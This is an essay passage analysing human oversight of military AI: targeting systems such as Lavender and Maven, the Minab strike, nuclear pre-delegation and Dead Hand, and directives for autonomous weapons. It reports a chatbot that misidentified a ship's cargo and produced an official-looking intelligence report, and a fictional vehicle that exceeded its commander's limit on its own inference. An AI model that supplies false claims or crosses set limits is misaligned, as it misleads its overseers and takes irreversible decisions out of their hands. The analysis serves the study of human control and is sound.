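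*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses Army and Navy air-defense incidents alongside accidents with Tesla's Autopilot and with Boeing and Airbus planes. It argues that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. The Patriot crews' training had increased it. But distrust of the machine would not have prevented every air-defense disaster. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the plane climbing, while some crew members reported that it was diving toward them.

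### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officer said he had "zero added-value" beyond a stamp of approval.

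The officers said the military had manually checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time, and then approved its wide use. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch some mistakes, because the armed groups' fighters are nearly all men, but it would not catch the mistake if the system had confused a male civil defense worker with a fighter.

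The military rejected this description. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked, and denied using AI to identify terrorists. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be accurate. The military described what its rules require, and the officers described what they did during a few intense weeks. The rules may have demanded an independent examination while commanders tolerated a 20-second one. Outsiders can't tell without records of how long reviewers spent on targets and how many they rejected. The most useful figure would be the rejection rate for names known to be wrong, but nobody has published one.

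### Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school and the area next to it in the city of Minab. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language summary of Bloomberg's investigation, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

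American records listed the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and recorded this in an intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes these details from the Los Angeles Times. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Satellite images had shown new walls and entrances separating the school from the base for almost ten years, but a reviewer who checked the official database would still have found the site listed as a naval facility.

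Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and approved the strikes for what two sources called "expediency". The system had flagged the problem and people overrode it, so this is not automation bias in the usual sense. The warnings didn't identify the building as a school, but they gave commanders a reason to find out what it was.

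The role of AI is still in dispute. Palantir's Maven software combines more than 150 sources of data and helped the military strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error. Reviewers would have checked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the attack, so the pace of one strike every 86 seconds doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each target. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike.

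Even if all of this is true, people may have relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. Калинин reports that some staff at Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, expected the software to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. An analyst who expected this would have had less reason to look at a recent photograph. There were also fewer people assigned to look, because the Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one, and none of the teams reviewed the school.

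In March, Military Times reported that a central question for the inquiries was whether a human had verified the target. The Pentagon had released no findings by early July, when AP (2026) published its own reconstruction, and still had not published its inquiry in late October.

Centcom, the Pentagon and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building. The military has also added more public information and stricter procedures for updating planned targets. Maven still can't correct the official database by itself.

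These changes should help, because they bring in evidence that doesn't come from the old record. They may also make analysts less careful with anything the software doesn't flag. Suppose 60 proposed targets rest on outdated records, and careful analysts would catch half of them, leaving 30. If Maven flags 42 and the analysts reject those but catch only a tenth of the other 18, about 16 remain. That is fewer wrong strikes than before, but only 9 would remain if the analysts had stayed as careful with the unflagged targets.

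Better records may not solve the wider problem. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries mainly use these systems to produce as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. The US-Israeli campaign had hit 13,000 targets after a month. A military that measures success this way will tend to treat careful reviewers as obstacles.

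### The Chinese ship

A false report from the same war nearly caused a confrontation with China. The report, which circulated in the spring, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN).

Schuler (2026) recounts in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed troops were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and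 called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since boarding a ship doesn't usually lead to war. Centcom did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Human review worked here, though very late, when officials went back to the evidence behind the report and stopped the operation. Everyone who had read only the finished report saw a familiar format and had no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. Requiring more of those readers to sign off probably wouldn't have exposed the problem. Like the Cold War false alarms, this case became public as a near miss, so we can't tell from it how often such reports get through.

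The table compares what the people who approved or prepared each action had in front of them with what might have exposed the error.

| Case | What they saw | Time available | What might have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | A track that software had labeled a missile | About a minute | Data from the wider air-defense network |
| Lavender | A name the system had marked, with supporting data | About 20 seconds, according to an officer | An independent look at who the person was |
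| Minab | A database entry for a naval facility, with warnings about its age | Probably a day or two | Recent images, or the analyst's 2019 note |
| Chinese ship | An intelligence report in the standard format | Long enough to check | The intelligence behind the report |

### A thousand targets

The source of a reviewer's information can matter more than the reviewer's diligence. In an invented example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the wrong targets leaves 20 wrong strikes, while one who catches 10 percent leaves 90.

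Suppose 40 of the 100 wrong proposals are wrong because the software misread an image, and 60 because the official record is out of date. A conscientious reviewer compares every proposal with the image and the record. He catches 80 percent of the misread images, but he can't catch any of the errors caused by outdated records because he is using the same record as the software.

| Reviewer | Misread images caught (of 40) | Outdated records caught (of 60) | Wrong strikes left |
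|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of all errors | 32 | 48 | 20 |
| Catches 10% of all errors | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| Careful, but relies on the record | 32 | 0 | 68 |
| Two careful reviewers who both rely on the record | 38 | 0 | 62 |

The second careful reviewer prevents only about six more wrong strikes, and a third would prevent one or two. Adding reviewers cannot bring the total below 60 unless one of them has newer information. In the odds formula, justified and unjustified attacks have the same chance of passing review when the error is in the record.

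If the army audits its strikes against the same database, the 60 outdated targets will look correct, and it will count 8 mistakes instead of 68. It may even conclude that the reviewers are good enough to need less time.

### What a real check needs

To judge rather than only approve, the person in the loop first needs independent information, such as a new photograph, a call to someone who can see the building, or a database that a different team maintains. Two screens that draw on the same file are not independent sources.

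The reviewer also needs time to use the information. For planned strikes, the amount of time available is partly a staffing decision, though armies often present the lack of it as a fact of war. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. The longer reviews would take roughly 50 analysts a month of eight-hour days. A large military could provide the staff if it thought the reviews were worthwhile. A Patriot crew with a missile apparently on the way can't gain time by adding staff, so the information has to be on its screen before the emergency begins.

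The reviewer also needs the authority to stop the attack, or at least to hold it until somebody answers a question. In Minab, commanders had that authority but did not use it. The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 could record what he saw but apparently could not remove the site from the target list.

Authority to block a strike means little if using it ruins an officer's career. Suppose a reviewer would suffer equally for blocking a good target and for approving a wrong one, but superiors discover only one wrong strike in ten. If he cares only about his career, he should approve a target unless he is more than 91 percent sure it is wrong. Most officers care about more than their careers, but the incentive still pushes them toward approval. Promising not to punish refusals only partly fixes this. The army also has to investigate wrong strikes and tell reviewers what it found, so the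 secrecy around Minab is a practical problem as well as a political one. According to CNN's sources, Centcom restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while they were still launching strikes.

Meeting all four requirements would not guarantee good judgment. The experienced radiologists had the image, but a wrong suggestion from the software still misled them more than half the time. Hiding the software's answer at first would probably help, but it takes longer. For weapons that must react within seconds, meeting the requirements before each shot may be impossible.

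### Do nuclear chains do better?

People who assess missile warnings have better independent information than most target reviewers, because they have the two-sensor rule and can check a display with the sensor sites, as they did in 1979 and 1980. A comparable rule for conventional strikes would require two sources that could not both be wrong for the same reason.

Warning officers also expect false alarms, whereas a target reviewer gets used to proposals being sound, and more so as the software improves. If only one proposal in a hundred is wrong, he may work a whole shift without seeing a mistake. But expecting false alarms could also lead warning officers to dismiss a real attack.

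Warning crews have only three minutes, while a team planning a strike on a building may have days. The planners of the Minab strike were much better placed to check their information than Petrov was. That makes their failure harder to excuse, and also means a conventional review could be better than a nuclear one if an army wanted it to be.

The president has more authority than anyone else in either chain and no superior who could punish a refusal. But presidents have only minutes to decide and, as Weiner points out, lack full access to the targeting plans. Officers lower down have less protection from punishment. Hering lost his career for asking a question, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log up to date.

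The strongest human check in the nuclear chain is probably the assessment of the warning rather than the president's choice, which most governments promise to protect. AI could weaken this assessment without removing anyone from the loop. If one program combined the satellite and radar data and gave officers a single verdict, they would still have three minutes to do the same job, but they would lose the separate sources that let their predecessors recognize a false alarm.

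## Whether a decision made in advance is a human decision

Deciding before an emergency gives a person time to gather information, ask for advice and think. Nuclear-armed states have relied on advance decisions for decades, partly because their leaders might be dead or out of contact when a decision is needed. A commander who sends a weapon to search an area for targets also decides in advance, but the facts can change between the decision and the attack.

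### Eisenhower's instructions

Pre-delegation gives someone authority to use a weapon in circumstances that a superior has defined in advance. American policy provided for it from March 1956 but left any such authorization to the president, according to The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*. Later that year, President Dwight Eisenhower authorized air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. In late 1959 he approved broader instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

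The government kept these instructions secret for about four decades. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the main text. A commander could use nuclear weapons after, for example, a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first. A commander's authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

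Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He insisted that a commander know an attack on the United States had really happened before retaliating for it. The orders to the bomber force, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, therefore required confirmation by approved procedures and a complete loss of contact with the Joint Chiefs. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also told the commander to warn his crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

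The instructions permitted a response but did not order one. Eisenhower chose the commanders and the circumstances years ahead, but the commander would still have had to judge whether those circumstances had arisen and whether to fire. He could refuse after looking at the facts, but he could also get them wrong. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that a commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy kept the instructions anyway, and in 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson renew them.

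The limits were also hard to enforce. Eisenhower expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. But according to Daniel Ellsberg, the Pacific commander regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day, and he had passed similar authority to his subordinates, who regularly lost contact with him.

Another American plan shows that a decision made in advance can be badly suited to the actual event. Until October 1968, the plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack left the president dead or missing, even if the attack was not nuclear and no matter who was responsible. Johnson replaced it with a limited response against the country that had attacked. Blair said that the Clinton administration quietly rolled back pre-delegation around 1993, but whether any of it remains is secret.

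### The letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines, after officials explain what the missiles would do. Each letter stays in a safe on board. The submarine's commander opens it only if he has lost contact with Britain and a series of checks suggests that the government no longer exists. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

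The choices in the letter reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A prime minister can consider for days whether it would be right to kill millions of people after deterrence has failed, far longer than an American president would have during an attack. But the prime minister doesn't know who will attack, why, or who will still be alive in either country, and so can decide little in advance beyond that question of principle.

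The commander may not know much more. He would still have to establish that Britain had been destroyed, and he and his officers could refuse to launch, since they would have to carry it out themselves. Because the letters are secret, an order not to retaliate deters an attack just as well as an order to retaliate.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, described how it worked. A senior official would switch it on in a crisis. The system would then monitor seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it would check the communication links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a while, probably between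 15 minutes and an hour, it would shut down. If the links had failed, it would give launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. Those officers could launch small rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles.

In this account people decide twice, once when they switch the system on and once in the bunker. Other accounts differ. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the system would launch all the missiles automatically. The same year another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. In 1993 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms, said Dead Hand had been operational since the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Viktor Surikov, from a Soviet missile institute, said engineers had designed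 an automatic version but the military rejected it on Korobushin's advice, which conflicts with Korobushin's own account.

Later researchers mostly accept the version with officers in the bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but nobody outside the Russian military can confirm how it works now. The officers' presence matters a great deal because they are the last people who could notice that something is wrong. They might have little information to judge by, though, since the decision would pass to them only after they had lost contact with everyone else.

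| Arrangement | Decision in advance | Information at that time | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | The president chose which commanders could fire, and after what kinds of attack | Forecasts of how a war might begin | The commander, then the crews |
| Letters of last resort | The prime minister chooses whether to retaliate, or leaves the choice to someone else | A briefing, but nothing about the actual war | The submarine's commander and officers |
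| Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | Leaders switch it on, which transfers authority if contact fails | A crisis, perhaps with a warning that may be false | The officers in the bunker |

### The case for automatic retaliation

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as fundamentally defensive and notes that the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want the United States to build its own version. Lowther and McGiffin argue that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less and less time to respond. In their view, an enemy that thinks it can destroy the command system first may be tempted to try, and automatic retaliation would remove that temptation.

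Yarynich argued that deciding in advance to retaliate, by switching on Perimeter, could make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who hears of an attack and fears losing the chance to respond may launch on a false alarm. With Perimeter on, the leader can wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the attack is real. But submarines that can survive a first strike give a leader the same reason to wait, without an automatic trigger.

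Automation could also make a threat more believable. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate would be suicidal, so the enemy may assume that a human leader is bluffing. A computer has no fear of the consequences, and handing it the decision removes the leader's ability to back down, like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. President Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian warning systems detected a NATO missile launch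 or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

Each person in the first two experiments read only one version, while each member of Parliament (MP) in the third read both, in random order. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automatic.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
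| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference, about 39% in both |
| Support for using force despite the threat | Lower | Slightly lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying the automatic threat, compared with 10.9 percent for Putin's own threat. The wording may have contributed to this difference, because one sentence said outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second experiment dropped that sentence, and the effect on willingness to back down was then too uncertain to rely on.

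Puzzlingly, the MPs thought the automatic threat no more likely to lead to nuclear use, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought a machine would give them a better excuse to back down. The experiments did not test either explanation.

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch "incredibly dangerous" and stress that their results are no reason to adopt it. They describe the evidence as somewhat inconsistent and think the incentive to automate may be limited, since the MPs' estimates did not change. Their study also made the threat unusually easy to believe. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine was on, and the enemy could suspect a hidden off switch. The American and Soviet governments gave up much of the benefit of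 such a threat by keeping their arrangements secret.

### False alarms and credibility

Members of the public thought that automation raised the chance of an accidental launch about as much as it raised the chance that Russia would carry out its threat. Automation makes both the threat more believable and a false alarm more dangerous because nobody will stop to ask whether a launch is justified.

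A rough calculation shows how reliable the machine would have to be. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear attack each year, and automatic retaliation reduces that risk by a tenth. The machine would then prevent one attack every 10,000 years on average. If an accidental launch would be as bad as an attack, the machine can cause no more than one in that time without doing more harm than good. Suppose also that its warning sensors produce one serious false alarm every ten years, which is optimistic given that the American system produced three between November 1979 and June 1980. The machine would have to recognize at least 999 out of 1,000 false alarms. To be 95 percent confident of that, engineers would need to test it on about 3,000 realistic false alarms without a failure, and nobody has that many real ones to model the tests on.

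A machine that waits for nuclear explosions on its own soil, as Perimeter does, should have far fewer false alarms than one that reacts to radar or satellite data. But an accident or a terrorist bomb in the capital could produce both the explosion and the broken communication links, which is close to what McNamara feared. The machine in the experiment would react just because it detected aircraft, so it would be much more dangerous than Perimeter.

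This calculation assumes the government wants to minimize the total risk of nuclear war. A leader who hopes to keep Estonia may accept a higher risk, because he would get the territory while other countries share the danger.

### Deciding before an autonomous weapon launches

A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to search an area normally knows far more about the attack than a prime minister writing a letter of last resort. Wood (2026) argues that this can be enough for meaningful human control, even if nobody can contact the weapon afterward. He distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them, and thinks control depends on the policy loop. The commander can choose the place, hours, sensors and kind of target, and can limit the range and warhead. Armies already accept something similar when they lay anti-tank mines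 or fire long-range artillery.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites, or use it near farms only at night. Wood contrasts this weapon with decision-support software, which may lead people to defer to a machine even though they approve every strike. On this view, an officer who carefully planned an autonomous attack may have made more of the decision than one who pressed a button.

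But Wood's idea of control is undemanding. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun and is using it with gross negligence. If so, showing that a person was in control doesn't show that the attack was justified. Wood also rejects the tracking condition because the law has never required weapons to respond to moral reasons. That argument is reasonable for a grenade, which explodes within seconds of someone looking at the target, but less so for a weapon that strikes long after the decision to use it.

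Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a way to make the earlier decision more careful. A patient can sign an advance care directive that tells doctors which treatments to give or withhold if the patient can no longer decide. Similarly, a commander would sign an "advance control directive" before an autonomous system goes out of contact. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep. Before signing, the commander would work with lawyers and technical experts through simulations that slow down fast events, such as a cyberattack, and speed up slow ones, such as an undersea patrol. A commander's decision to sign would not be valid if it were based on misleading information.

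The medical comparison also shows how deciding in advance can fail. Devitt concedes that there is ample evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways patients did not foresee. She answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for. This works only to the extent that they can also restrict its surroundings. In a new situation, a doctor or relative can work out what a patient would have wanted, whereas a weapon that follows its directive to the letter will attack even if the person who gave the directive would not have wanted it to.

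Devitt introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" for this kind of responsibility without constant control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses it for something looser. The paper starts from mission command, a military practice in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it. In its fictional example, an unmanned vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to a hospital. The commander has told it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the route and the detour would add 7 percent, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier, and the commander approves when he finds out.

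Most people would want an ambulance to do that. An armed drone that crossed its boundary because it inferred that its commander wanted to hit the tank on the other side would be different, because the commander could not undo the deaths by disapproving later. The vehicle's flexibility is valuable when the situation changes, but it also means the commander did not decide on the 7 percent detour in advance. For lethal force, Hepworth and colleagues' approach needs limits that no inferred purpose can override.

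Under a third proposal, people would certify the weapon and the choice of target but would not have to approve each attack. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, proposed this in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). A senior official would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. Tests would also have to prove that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people do. She points out that pilots judge badly under pressure. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard.

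In 2019 Cummings thought weapons could meet this standard only for fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges. Machine vision has improved enormously since then, so a weapon might now meet it for some moving targets too. Certification can still miss errors like the one in her other example, the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three journalists. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but planners had supplied the wrong ones for a nearby warehouse. A weapon that has beaten human pilots in a thousand tests may also be the wrong one to use in conditions unlike those tests.

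### Six hours over farmland

Suppose that at 6 a.m. a commander sends a weapon to search ten square kilometers of farmland for enemy tanks until noon. A drone has just photographed the whole area, and there are no civilians in it. At 8:30 families begin to leave a nearby town on tractors. By 9 they have stopped to rest at a farm where a tank is hidden, and the weapon finds the tank.

The weapon could attack a tractor by mistake. It could also attack the tank, as the commander intended, and kill the families next to it. Better recognition of tanks would prevent the first outcome but not the second. The table shows what the commander could have known at launch.

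| Fact that bears on the attack | Could the commander know it at 6 a.m.? |
|---|---|
| Tanks are lawful targets | Yes |
| The weapon sometimes confuses tractors with tanks | Yes, from tests |
| The area is empty of civilians | Yes, but only for 6 a.m. |
| Civilians will come during the morning | Only as a probability, from roads, farm work and fighting near the town |
| The tank's crew will surrender | No |
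| Destroying the tank will still matter at 9 | Only as a forecast |
| Expected civilian deaths will be excessive | No, because this depends on the facts that are still uncertain |

The commander made a human decision by any ordinary standard, and it may have been a good one at 6 a.m., but by 9 it no longer fit the facts. A person who had to approve the attack at 9 might have stopped it if they had a current picture of the farm, but would have approved it if they had only the 6 a.m. photograph. A planned cruise missile strike can have the same problem, since a missile fired from 1,600 kilometers away takes almost two hours to arrive.

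A commander can keep the earlier judgment valid by limiting how much is likely to change. The expected number of civilian groups that one mission harms is roughly

*r* × *A* × *t* × *h*

where *r* is the number of groups that arrive per square kilometer per hour, *A* is the area, *t* is the time in hours and *h* is the chance that the weapon harms a group that arrives. In this example one group normally enters the ten square kilometers every 20 hours, so *r* is 0.005. A crude weapon that attacks anything with a hot engine has an *h* of 50 percent. A better one has an *h* of 2 percent, because it attacks only when several sensors confirm a tank and no people are visible nearby.

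| Mission over ten square kilometers | Groups harmed per 100 missions |
|---|---|
| Crude weapon, six hours | 15 |
| Crude weapon, one hour | 2.5 |
| Crude weapon, 24 minutes | 1 |
| Better weapon, six hours | 0.6 |
| Better weapon, six hours, ten times as many arrivals | 6 |
| Better weapon, one hour, ten times as many arrivals | 1 |

If the army will accept harm to one group of civilians per 100 missions, the crude weapon may search all ten square kilometers for 24 minutes, or two-thirds of a square kilometer for six hours. The better weapon may search the whole area all morning, but not if the town might empty. The commander therefore has to use the highest arrival rate that is reasonably likely, not the average. The formula doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable, which depends on what destroying the tank would achieve. It also slightly understates the benefit of short missions,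 because civilians who arrive early in a long mission spend more time in danger.

Whether a decision made in advance stays valid depends as much on the type of target as on the time elapsed. A warship far out at sea is unlikely to stop being a military target, and few civilians will come near it, so a decision to attack it may stay valid for many hours. The facts that justify attacking a fighter on foot can change in seconds. He may drop his rifle, be wounded or turn out to be a farmer, and the commander can't know any of this at launch. A time limit short enough to deal with that would come close to requiring a decision on the spot. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people fits this difference well.

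Roff and Moyes wanted a person to start an attack while the information was still relevant. One way to do this is to list in the directive the assumptions that would cancel the decision if they proved false, such as that the road is empty or that the battle is still under way, and to have someone check that they still hold. If a scout reports tractors on the road at 8:35, the scout should be able to get the weapon recalled.

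Eisenhower's instructions gave commanders authority when communications failed and withdrew it when contact was restored. A weapon over farmland should follow the opposite rule and lose its permission to attack when contact fails, because contact is the only way to learn that the area has changed. The commander could give permission for 30 minutes at a time and renew it only after checking the area again. Civilians who arrived unnoticed would then be at risk for at most half an hour, as long as the next check found them. But an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming its communications. An army that can't accept this has to choose a first mission so short, small or far from civilians that the permission needs no renewal.
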